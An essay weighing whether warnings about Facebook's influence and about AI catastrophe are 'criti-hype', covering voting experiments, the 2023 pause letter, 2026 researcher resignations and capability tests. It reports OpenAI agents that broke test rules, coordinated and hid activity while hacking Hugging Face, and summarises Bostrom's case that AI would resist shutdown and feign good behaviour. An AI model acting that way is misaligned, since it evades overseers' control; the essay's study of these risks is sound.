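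The second trial produced an estimated 270,000 extra votes, two-thirds of them from close friends of people who got the banner. The effect was smaller than in 2010, but the difference could be chance, and a presidential election leaves fewer people to mobilise, so the trial doesn't show whether the method was becoming less effective. Facebook employees co-wrote both papers, which is a reason for some caution, but random assignment and public voting records make the results much better evidence than a sales pitch.

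### False news, news feeds and advertisements

Many people who blamed Facebook for Donald Trump's victory in 2016 thought that fake news had changed voters' minds, which is harder than getting supporters to vote. Guess, Nagler and Tucker (2019), in *Less than you think*, surveyed 3,500 Americans during that campaign and, with permission, collected the Facebook posts of 1,191 of them. Only 8.5 percent had shared any article from a fake news site (18.1 percent of Republicans and 3.5 percent of Democrats). People over 65 shared nearly seven times as many of these articles as the youngest group, after the researchers allowed for politics, education and how many links people shared overall.

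Sharing rates don't measure how many people see fake news, because one person's post can reach hundreds of readers. The researchers couldn't see what appeared in anyone's feed, and about half of the Facebook users in the survey declined to share their data. The rate also varies with the setting. *Who shares fake news on social media* reports that 13.8 percent of participants in six African countries shared a false article about vaccines, but the two figures are hard to compare because the researchers in that study showed participants the article themselves.

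In 2017, the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow estimated how many votes fake news could have moved. They assumed that a fake article was about as persuasive as a television campaign advertisement. The articles in their database would then have changed vote shares by "hundredths of a percentage point", according to a passage in Techdirt, much less than Trump's margin in the states that decided the 2016 election. They had not measured how persuasive the articles were, so the estimate is reassuring only if their assumption is roughly right.

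Later experiments changed the news feed itself. During the 2020 election, academics worked with Meta, Facebook's parent company, on a series of trials with consenting users. In one, published in *Science* in 2023, Guess and a large team replaced the usual ranking of posts with chronological order for three months. People spent less time on Facebook and Instagram, but the researchers found no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge. In another, published in *Nature* the same year, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues studied about 23,000 Facebook users and showed some of them about a third fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. Again, attitudes did not measurably change.

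These trials are strong evidence against the idea that "the algorithm" can remake someone's politics within a few months. They can't rule out slower effects over many years, or strong effects on a few vulnerable people that don't show up in an average. Each participant also still had friends whose feeds were unchanged. The trials tested feeds, so they provide little evidence about chatbots that argue with a person directly.

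The evidence on targeted advertising is more mixed than Doctorow suggests. He says Procter & Gamble stopped spending $100 million a year on online ads and saw no drop in sales. If so, that money was probably wasted, but there was no comparison group, and a company with such well-known brands may have little to gain from advertising.

A 2017 study by the psychologist Sandra Matz and colleagues looks better for the industry. They guessed people's personalities from their Facebook likes and found that advertisements matched to personality led to up to 50 percent more purchases than mismatched ones. Other researchers objected that Facebook's delivery software had influenced who saw which version, so the two audiences may have differed from the start. Even if the result is sound, only 390 of the about 3.1 million people who were shown the advertisements in the cosmetics trial bought anything.

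Lucas adds that perfect control wouldn't make commercial sense anyway. People have only so much money, so every guaranteed sale for one advertiser reduces what the others can sell.

### Finding people instead of persuading them

Doctorow thinks that advertising on Facebook is useful because it finds the right people. On Machines Like Us, he gave the example of refrigerators, which most people rarely buy but people who have just bought a house are much more likely to want. If targeting raises a seller's success rate from a millionth of a percent to a hundred-thousandth of a percent, the advertisement becomes ten times as effective, even though nearly everyone still ignores it.

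He explains online extremism in a similar way. The internet helps people with unpopular views, whether transgender rights supporters or white supremacists, find each other without announcing those views to their neighbours. So he describes online radicalisation as "a kind of homecoming". The internet also helps swindlers find people who will buy fake vaccine cards.

Finding people can still change what they believe. If Facebook recommends an anti-vaccine group to a worried mother looking for advice about sleep, she may come to believe things she would never have sought out. Taylor Owen, the podcast's host, suggested to Doctorow that targeting doesn't need to be all-powerful to do damage. Doctorow conceded that some people might not have turned against vaccines if they had never seen the message. He thought people badly hurt by institutions would have ended up somewhere dysfunctional anyway,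 but he offered no test of this.

Doctorow also credits Facebook's software with more power than his jokes about mind-control rays suggest. In *The Curse of Concentration*, Hill quotes passages from the book in which Doctorow supposes that Facebook's advertisements work one time in a thousand. The company therefore needs people to stay on the site much longer, and keeps them there by putting inflammatory posts into their groups. Doctorow thinks the software has become quite good at working out what will make people angry. A company that can start arguments among its users whenever it likes has considerable influence over their behaviour, even if it can't decide which side they take.

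Doctorow argues that the companies' real power is monopoly. If the dominant search engine gives a wrong answer, people believe it because they have little reason to look elsewhere. Apple alone decides which apps an iPhone can run, so the Chinese government could order it to remove apps that protected people's privacy from the state. He also blames monopoly for the spread of conspiracy theories. Large companies capture their regulators, the regulators fail to stop disasters such as the opioid epidemic, and people who have lost relatives stop believing official advice about vaccines. This is plausible, but he supports it with history and reporting, a lower standard of evidence than he applies to Facebook's advertising.

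The dispute matters because it changes what governments should do. According to Doctorow, Zuboff thinks breaking up the companies would only put a dangerous weapon into more hands. He wants to break them up because he thinks the danger comes from their size. He also worries that governments will make Facebook police its users' speech, since only giant companies can afford the staff and software to do this, and governments would then need to keep them big. When Owen asked why governments couldn't use both competition law and data protection, Doctorow agreed that they could, so they can at least pass privacy laws without first settling the argument about persuasion.

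### How far the charge holds

Doctorow agrees with people who reply to him that surveillance is harmful even if it never persuades anyone. He told Owen that the main harm is knowing that somebody is watching you, followed by what people who want to hurt you can do with the data. American police, for example, have ordered Google to name everyone whose phone was at a protest, which Google can do without predicting or influencing anyone. Lucas also worries less about creepy advertisements than about states tracking and neutralising their opponents.

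For this reason, the charge of criti-hype doesn't apply to much of Zuboff's book. Lucas regards its central claims as economic, about how companies take people's data and profit from it, and he criticises them on those grounds. He doubts, for instance, that a company can steal a record of somebody's behaviour, since the person loses nothing they had before. Some of the control Zuboff describes also works without persuasion. For example, an insurer doesn't need to understand a driver's mind to switch off the car's engine when the driver misses a payment.

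Her fear predates Facebook. She studied at Harvard with B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who wanted to shape behaviour with rewards, and in 1988 she was already imagining workplace computers as a way to run a society on his principles. But she took from the industry the belief that the technology now worked. As Doctorow said on the podcast, "they vastly overstate their ability, and she believes them." The charge of criti-hype is fair against that belief, because the effects researchers have measured are tiny compared with the engineered behaviour she describes, but it doesn't apply to her objection to data collection.

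The charge is fairer still against Harris's "mind control machine" and the scenes with Ben. If the three programs can't steer Ben, they can't get him to the rally, and the film shows only a boy who spends too long on his phone, which may also be a serious problem. Loeb dislikes the film and distrusts its repentant insiders, but he agrees that companies design phones and apps to hold people's attention. He also accuses Facebook and YouTube of actively pushing violent, xenophobic material. Neither complaint requires him to believe that the companies control anyone's mind.

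A critic who warns that Facebook could tip a very close election by reminding only one side to vote isn't engaging in criti-hype, since the 2010 trial supports the warning. Sceptics can also understate the influence of social media. Stein, in *A corrective to the disinfo corrective*, agrees with Bernstein that it is preposterous to blame the January 6 attack on the US Capitol solely on social media, but accuses him of a kind of "technological nihilism". Bernstein himself wrote that social media platforms were "a new and important part of the picture", and the evidence doesn't justify a weaker claim.

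## The charge against warnings of AI catastrophe

Since March 2023, sceptics have described warnings that AI could cause human extinction as criti-hype. These warnings can't be tested by experiment, whereas researchers could test whether Facebook controls minds by changing people's news feeds and measuring what they did next. People who warn of extinction have to argue from what AI systems do now, from forecasts about later systems, and from theories about how a very capable machine would behave.

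### The pause letter

The target that month was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it. They asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories didn't act quickly. They stated as fact that AI systems were "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks", and asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take every job, or "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

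The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called the open letter's statement about human-competitive systems "an example of criti-hype" in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a post on their blog, AI Snake Oil. OpenAI had publicised GPT-4's scores on exams for lawyers and doctors, and the letter cited the company's own paper. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that a test designed for people reveals little about how useful a program is. Someone who passes the bar exam usually has other skills that a lawyer needs, such as noticing when a client has left something out, but a program can pass without them.

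Narayanan and Kapoor also thought the signatories had overlooked security problems with existing models. Users had got confidential details out of almost every chatbot, and a hacker who took over an AI assistant might steal its owner's data or shut down other systems. The two accepted that somebody should think about the long term, but they dismissed the fear of losing control of civilisation as one of several "sci-fi worries" that diverted resources from urgent problems.

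Their charge fits the claim about GPT-4. The drafters' only sources for it were OpenAI, which sold the product, and "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a paper by researchers at Microsoft. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer and had invested billions of dollars in it.

The Future of Life Institute responded to the accusation of hype in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It repeated that AI systems were already human-competitive at many tasks, without giving better evidence. It was more careful about the future. It assumed that artificial general intelligence was possible and would come sooner than many people had expected, but added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." A reader can accept a warning in that form without believing that anyone has built such a system.

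The drafters had also cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Its title compares a language model to a parrot because the model strings words together using statistical patterns, without understanding them. The four criticised the letter in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They supported some of its recommendations, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. According to the summary at the top of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations" that deploy it.

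This complaint goes further than the one about exams. A better test could have answered Narayanan and Kapoor by showing that GPT-4 was as capable as the signatories believed, but it wouldn't have satisfied someone who thinks that talk of "powerful digital minds" hides the people responsible. Mitchell also had a more practical objection, telling Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4". The institute's staff suggested measuring this by the amount of computation used to train a model.

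In May 2023, a one-sentence statement compared the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war. It made no claim about what any existing system could do, so the objection to the pause letter doesn't apply to it. But its more than 350 signatories included Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023). Their companies sold AI, which gave sceptics a different reason to be suspicious.

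### Doomers and boosters

Bender, writing on social media, called the idea that text generators would turn on humanity "unscientific nonsense". She said it flatters their makers anyway, because if AI "could take over the world, it must be something amazing". She and Alex Hanna complained in Scientific American about the "end-of-days hype" around AI firms, and in 2025 they published a book on the subject.

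In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna describe a meeting in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, asked his guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna think the notation makes a guess look like a measurement, and they call such estimates "based in fantasy rather than data or empirical fact". They suspect that powerful people like to imagine themselves saving humanity. AI has already harmed people such as Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his two young daughters because a face recognition program had wrongly matched him with a thief.

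The critics are right about the notation. There is no record of earlier civilisations that built such machines, so nobody can count how often it ended badly, and answers from 0 to 90 percent are about what one would expect from guesses. But the guest who said 0 had no more data than the guest who said 90, so if the lack of data makes the alarming numbers worthless, it makes the reassuring ones worthless too.

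### Coxon, Hubinger and their critics

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from an enormous collection of text, resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that he didn't call their safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate under competitive pressure, because researchers who see the hazards keep working for fear that a rival will go faster if they stop. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes his forecast that AI models "will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything".

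Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He added that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and superintelligence means a system far more capable than any person. Hubinger's estimate is about systems that don't exist yet. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he rates the current risk as low.

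Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people, far more than earlier similar warnings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares them with Jan Leike's very similar post about resigning from OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views. An earlier appeal, in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, also had less effect. Lichtenberg thinks that public anger about data centres had made people receptive, and that they may then have copied one another's alarm. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence for or against him.

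About a week later, Richard Seymour published an article in Jacobin that treats such warnings as a bid for investment. Phillips quotes earlier, blunter remarks from X, in which Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a "PR game" that the industry had played for more than a decade. Those remarks are hard to reconcile with the article, where he grants that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. A sincere warning can work as advertising, but a "PR game" requires people who knowingly play it, and he doesn't identify any.

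Leigh Phillips answered in the same magazine the next day. He finds the suspicion understandable after the expensive excitement over cryptocurrency and the Metaverse, which seemed to come from many of the same Silicon Valley sources. But he argues that past false alarms don't rule out a real danger, and that a plausible story about motives can't replace examining the evidence. He points to worried people outside the industry, such as Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, though Bailey had warned about the banking system, not extinction. Phillips also claims less than Hubinger does. He thinks advanced AI could be far more dangerous than the sceptics admit, even if extinction isn't especially plausible.

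### The argument in steps

None of these critics sets out the whole case in order, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Warnings of AI catastrophe depend on claims about what AI can do or will soon be able to do.
2. The people who give the warnings got those claims from the AI industry.
3. The claims go beyond the evidence.
4. Repeating the claims helps the industry, by making its products look powerful and drawing attention from present harms.
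5. So the warnings are criti-hype, and nobody should take them seriously.

Few people would dispute that warnings of AI catastrophe depend on claims about AI's abilities, since a weak system couldn't kill everyone. Whether the warnings help the industry depends on how investors, customers and regulators respond. The history of the idea can help settle whether the warnings borrow the industry's claims, and AI's record so far can help settle whether they exaggerate. Even if they do both, it doesn't follow that they are wrong, because an exaggerated sales claim can still come true.

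### Did the worry come from the industry?

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate, and his subtitle calls extinction "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". Yet he also writes that Coxon and Hubinger were saying nothing new, and mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the warnings of the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company.

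The idea is much older than they are. In a 1951 lecture the mathematician Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage, though he didn't explain why they would.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave part of an answer in *Science* in 1960. He wrote that if a machine works too fast for people to interfere once they have started it, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Such a machine could do harm by carrying out its instructions, without any wish to rule.

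In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Although he saw the danger, he opened the same paper by saying that human survival depended on building the machine soon.

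Bostrom combined these ideas with his point that a capable machine needn't have the goals its designers wanted. He argued that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to stop people from switching it off or changing the goal, since either would prevent it from achieving that goal. It also has reasons to acquire money and computers, which would help it achieve more. If it can foresee that people would object, it has a reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it.

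A reader could get this entire argument from Turing, Wiener, Good and Bostrom without reading a press release. The pause letter also cites mostly people with no AI to sell to support its claim that AI could pose profound risks. They include Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, though the letter also cites a few researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. It relies on OpenAI and Microsoft for what the machines could already do.

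Seymour's own history makes it harder to say that the worry came from the companies, whose promoters borrowed it from critics. Drawing on the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, he describes how Elon Musk, an early investor in OpenAI, used to say that climate change wouldn't kill everyone but AI might. That fear helped to justify setting up OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Dario Amodei, who later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with colleagues, shared the fear. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei debated the subject with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't exist then, and Amodei, according to Alexander, didn't work in technology.

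But they also use the worry. "The risk is the justification," Seymour writes. If reckless people are going to build the machine anyway, careful people have a reason to build it first, and to ask investors for the money. People who hear the argument from the companies' employees today may never learn that it began elsewhere. Senator Bernie Sanders came close to borrowing in Vinsel's sense when he offered the industry's word as evidence, supporting Coxon on the ground that the "very people building this technology admit" that it could threaten humanity's future.

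Many people with no stake in the companies hold the same fear. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. People who find the question important may be more likely to answer such a survey, and their opinions don't establish how dangerous AI is. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the fear is company messaging.

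Alexander also points to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Alexander overstates Hinton's independence when he writes that neither man was affiliated with a major AI company. Hinton worked at Google until 2023 and left so that he could speak freely. LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried. Some people who warn of catastrophe have lost or risked money by doing so. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left the company, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in 2024 by refusing to sign a promise not to disparage OpenAI.

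However, people can be independent of the companies' money and still depend on their information. The pause letter is dated only eight days after GPT-4's release. Bengio and Russell, who advised on the text, were university professors, but hardly anyone outside OpenAI and Microsoft had been able to study the model for long. As a result, people with nothing to sell repeated a company's test results.

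The charge that critics borrow their claims from AI companies is strongest when those claims concern what a particular model can do or when a better one will arrive, because the companies usually know and publish this first. The charge fails against the older argument that a very capable machine could be dangerous.

### What AI could do in 2023 and in 2026

Critics who call warnings of AI catastrophe exaggerated often treat three separate claims as one, as do many people who give the warnings. The claims concern what AI can do now, what it will be able to do later, and whether a capable system would turn on people. The first two need different evidence, and neither would establish the third.

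The signatories of the pause letter overstated what AI could do in March 2023. *Remote Labor Index*, published by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer, on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The best agent produced work at least as good as a human professional's on 2.5 percent of the projects. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection would lead one to expect roughly this result, even two and a half years after GPT-4's impressive exam scores.

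Over the next thirteen months, the best agent's success rate rose from one project in forty to about two in five. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent. It still failed at most of the projects, and plenty of work can't be done through a computer. But "human-competitive", which was hype in 2023, is now a fairly accurate description of its work on a large share of these projects.

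The sentence in the pause letter was about 2023, so the later score doesn't make it accurate. But the score does count against anyone who concluded from the exaggeration that the ability was far away. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a pause would sidetrack serious debate in favour of "fever dreams about AGI", a phrase that has held up less well than their point about exams.

Hacking is a second case, and here a government body ran the tests. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks, and this one imitated a company's. The institute had hardened it and planted no deliberate way in. The two OpenAI models took it over without help in every run they completed, and both did original security research along the way. GPT-6.2 Astra's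 median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April 2026.

The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had turned off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. A company with an alert security team would be a harder target. Still, a critic who cites this result relies on an outside test, which the signatories of the pause letter didn't have.

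Some of the sceptics' language now understates what the evidence shows AI can do. In May 2026 Bender described the companies' warnings as "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", in a BBC article summarised in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). The institute has since substantiated much of that power, at least for hacking. In Phillips's summary, Bender and Hanna's book describes AI as elaborate autocomplete that regularly invents things. That may be a fair description of how a language model produces text, but it doesn't limit what the text can do. If the model is connected to a computer, the words it predicts may be commands that break into a network.

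In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor thought of AI security mainly as people attacking AI systems. They were right that such attacks needed no leap in ability. By 2026 a leap in ability had made AI systems capable of carrying out attacks too.

### From the record to a forecast

Coxon predicted systems that can "hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight". The British institute's result makes the hacking claim easier to believe, but beating one undefended network falls far short of hacking anything. To support his forecast, Coxon said that "we have all witnessed the progress" in these areas. He was appealing to a public record, which readers can check without relying on company secrets.

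Jones compares such forecasts with the industry's other predictions. In 2004 Bill Gates promised that spam would end within two years, and fifteen years ago Musk said a man would walk on Mars within ten. People have good reason to discount any date a technology executive gives. But how AI models have performed is better evidence about AI than Musk's record on Mars, and since 2023 their performance has supported the view that progress would be rapid.

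It is less clear how far that record supports a forecast. A score on the Remote Labor Index can't go above 100 percent, and a perfect score would show that an agent could always match a human professional, not that it could do things no human can. Hubinger is worried about superintelligence, and as Jones notes, the route he has in mind is recursive self-improvement, the process Good described in 1965. Neither the freelance projects nor the simulated network tests for that. Predicting superintelligence within ten years from these results means extrapolating to something nobody has observed, though the extrapolation is reasonable enough to take seriously.

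### Would a capable system turn on people?

Seymour's main objection to the extinction theory is that a large language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. He describes it as a fixed function that runs only when somebody uses it, with no inner life and no activity between uses. Researchers may say that a model "wants" something because this helps them predict its output, but in his view the word describes a pattern in the output, not its cause. He accuses believers in the theory of forgetting this and taking the convenient wording literally, which leads them to imagine a machine whose goals produce new goals, such as staying switched on.

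Seymour's objection works well against anyone who imagines a machine that hates people, but less well against Wiener or Bostrom, whose arguments don't require a machine to have hatred or an inner life. A chess program doesn't want anything in Seymour's sense, but it will still capture an unprotected queen. AI agents also have a practical kind of persistence, because they can keep notes, use tools and continue with a task for hours. The remaining question is whether training will produce systems that keep pursuing something their makers didn't intend, even when people try to stop them, and only evidence can answer it.

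The benchmark results can't be used to answer the charge, because in those tests the models were doing what people had asked. The escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment is more relevant. The agents had been explicitly told not to use the web, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to Phillips, they went online anyway, worked together, and tried to hide their activity while they hacked Hugging Face. That is disobedience and concealment by real systems, which Bostrom could only imagine in 2014. But the company found out, and breaking the rules of a test is far from a lasting plan against humanity. Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

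Nathan Robinson, a left-wing magazine publisher whom Phillips quotes, asked how AI would kill literally everyone, and whether a robot would set up a secret laboratory and make a virus. In Seymour's summary of the theory, the system might copy itself onto other computers, take over biological laboratories or weapons, or pay people to work for it. The hacking result makes it more believable that a system could break into computers. It provides no evidence that a system could make a virus that kills everyone, and killing everyone is much harder than causing a terrible disaster.

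### What the record does to the odds

A simple calculation shows how much the record since 2023 can change an estimate like Hubinger's. The chance that AI causes extinction within ten years, by the route he fears, is the chance that it becomes far more capable than people, times the chance that such a system turns against them, times the chance that it then succeeds in killing them all.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that in 2023 an observer gave AI a 20 percent chance of becoming far more capable than people within ten years. She thought such a system would be 50 percent likely to turn on people and, if it did, 25 percent likely to kill everyone. She therefore put the chance of AI killing everyone in this way at 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.25, or 2.5 percent. By the end of 2026 she has seen the freelance scores and the hacking results, and she raises the chance of AI becoming that capable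 to 80 percent. If she changes nothing else, her estimate rises to 10 percent.

A second observer agrees with her about capability but, like Seymour, doesn't believe a language model can have goals of its own. He thinks a capable system has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning against people. The same evidence quadruples his estimate, as it did hers, but only from 0.005 percent to 0.02 percent, and he still sees nothing to worry about.

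Neither has misread the benchmarks, and higher scores on the same tests won't bring them much closer to agreement. He would have to change his mind if capable systems kept pursuing things nobody had asked for while people tried to stop them. She could lower her estimate if researchers looked hard for such behaviour, with methods that could catch a system hiding it, and found none.

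## Whether alarm helps the companies

A warning about AI helps AI companies only if it changes what somebody does. It might persuade investors and customers that the product is powerful, persuade officials that only the companies can control it, or draw attention away from people AI is already harming. People who accuse others of criti-hype usually assume at least one of these effects, but few have tried to measure any.

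### Danger as advertising

Warnings that a program might take over the world can help sell it even to investors who don't believe them, because an investor may conclude that a program its own engineers fear can surely answer a customer's email. Doctorow makes a version of this argument in his 2026 book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site for teaching ethics, he suspects AI companies of warning about the end of the world so that investors will think of their products as "disruptive". Investors hope to find the one company that will far outperform its competitors and make enormous profits, and a product that seems powerful enough to end the world can make its maker look like that company.

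Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) takes an example from OpenAI's "system card" for GPT-4, the document describing the model's training, failures and safety problems. The card included an alarming story about the model but left out the prompts and help people had given it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has since repeated the story in nearly the same form. Companies publish system cards voluntarily, and the article suggests that they make their products sound frightening because this is "the best advertising money can't buy". The omission was a fault, because it made GPT-4 look more independent than it was. But a company that hid its model's failures would deserve worse criticism, and the example doesn't show that the story led anyone to buy anything.

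*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) examines how ChatGPT became a sensation, using six companies' websites, public statements by 17 prominent technology figures and 86 *New York Times* articles. It identifies four recurring elements. Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge, although the programs often made things up. Journalists and users panicked about uncanny behaviour, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a reporter to leave his wife. The press portrayed technology giants as fighting a battle. Prominent people spoke of either apocalypse or salvation. Bareis puts the pause letter and the extinction statement in this last group, and argues that they won chatbots "maximum attention" while silencing questions about who owns the models and the data.

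This is good evidence that talk of doom was part of the excitement, but we can't tell how much it added, because we can't observe ChatGPT's launch without it. The two famous letters probably added nothing to the first rush of users. By Bareis's account, ChatGPT had reached 100 million users by February 2023, and the pause letter appeared only in late March. Fear may still have helped earlier, since Elon Musk called ChatGPT "scary good" within days of its release.

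*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for why investment and alarm grew together. ChatGPT impressed people, so some of them invested in AI, and the rush of investment made others worry about where it would lead. If so, the investment caused the alarm, rather than the other way around.

### Models too dangerous to release

The advertising theory seems to fit best when a company announces that it has built something too dangerous to sell. OpenAI came close to this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a program that could continue any piece of text. It released only a small version, fearing that people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. Newspapers ran stories about an AI too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused the company of stirring up fear while preventing others from checking its results. OpenAI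 then released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Crawford, a blogger who compared the episode with a later one, recalls that the mix of safety language, partial access and suspense "generated an enormous amount of attention". Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July, which is consistent with the advertising theory. But OpenAI had other work to show an investor, including a program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April.

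The later episode began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too good at hacking for general release. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the company said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave more than 40 technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to the model so they could repair their systems before others had similar models. It also gave them $100 million in credits for using it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model it wasn't selling to the public.

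The announcement immediately drew suspicion. Platformer's columnist acknowledged that such announcements can look like "a strange new form of marketing hype". For that reason, and because his fiancé works at Anthropic, he asked security experts what they thought. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called the repair project "a big deal, and really necessary". He expected that in about six months freely downloadable models would be as good as the best ones at finding bugs, and that any extortionist could then use them. Cisco's security chief was just as worried, though Cisco was one of Anthropic's partners. Crawford thought that legitimate concern and the pursuit of attention were becoming hard to tell apart.

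*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the model as "a step up over previous frontier models", with the largest gains in simulated attacks that take many steps. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, took the result as support for Anthropic's claims. OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements had much in common and both attracted great attention, but only Anthropic's was soon backed by an outside test. No one could have judged from the publicity alone which warning to take seriously.

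Mythos also shows how a product's danger can be a direct reason to buy it. Willison cites Drew Breunig's observation that the model did better in the institute's tests the more the testers spent running it. To protect a system, its owner would then have to spend more on looking for flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. If that is right, people who fear Mythos have a good reason to spend heavily on it.

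But Anthropic's caution led it to give up general sales of its best model, and later versions also went only to vetted organisations. In an announcement collected on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Anthropic apologised to customers because Mythos 5 had become unavailable. It restored access for some American organisations after the US government lifted export controls. A government that believes a company's warnings may stop the company from selling its product.

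### The only competent guardians

In November 2023, Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who used to work in the technology industry, gave a US Senate committee a subtler account of what companies gain. In *Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor* (2023), she said that several AI companies had cut or closed the teams that worked on ethics and on the harms of existing products. Many of the same companies then revived the work under the name "AI safety", and some sought government and charitable money to study dangers from future models. Meanwhile, many of their leaders warned that regulation would slow their efforts to deal with those dangers.

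The companies therefore offer to protect the public "as long as we stand aside and let them work". Vallor compared this offer with the promises of unaccountable kings. She quoted John Locke, who thought it absurd that people should guard against foxes but feel safe being eaten by lions.

Vallor's argument doesn't depend on the companies lying or being wrong. A senator who fully believes a company's warning can conclude that the company needs to be inspected. Vallor believes that many claims about AI destroying humanity are "wildly exaggerated", but she told the senators that if the danger is grave, the worst response would be to treat AI as something nobody can govern. She reminded them that Congress began regulating steamboats in 1838, when even experts often couldn't predict or explain boiler explosions. It took several attempts over decades, but it worked.

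Belsunces Gonçalves argues that by backing projects promoted as protecting humanity's future, venture capitalists can present themselves as stewards of that future and their riskiest investments as a moral duty.

The release of Mythos gave the guardian theory some support. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Platformer, pointed out that Anthropic, a private company, now knew of secret flaws in almost every well-known software project. Anthropic chose who would get help first, with very little regulation. But the US government hardly treated the company as a trusted guardian. It had tried to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A judge blocked the designation while the case continued.

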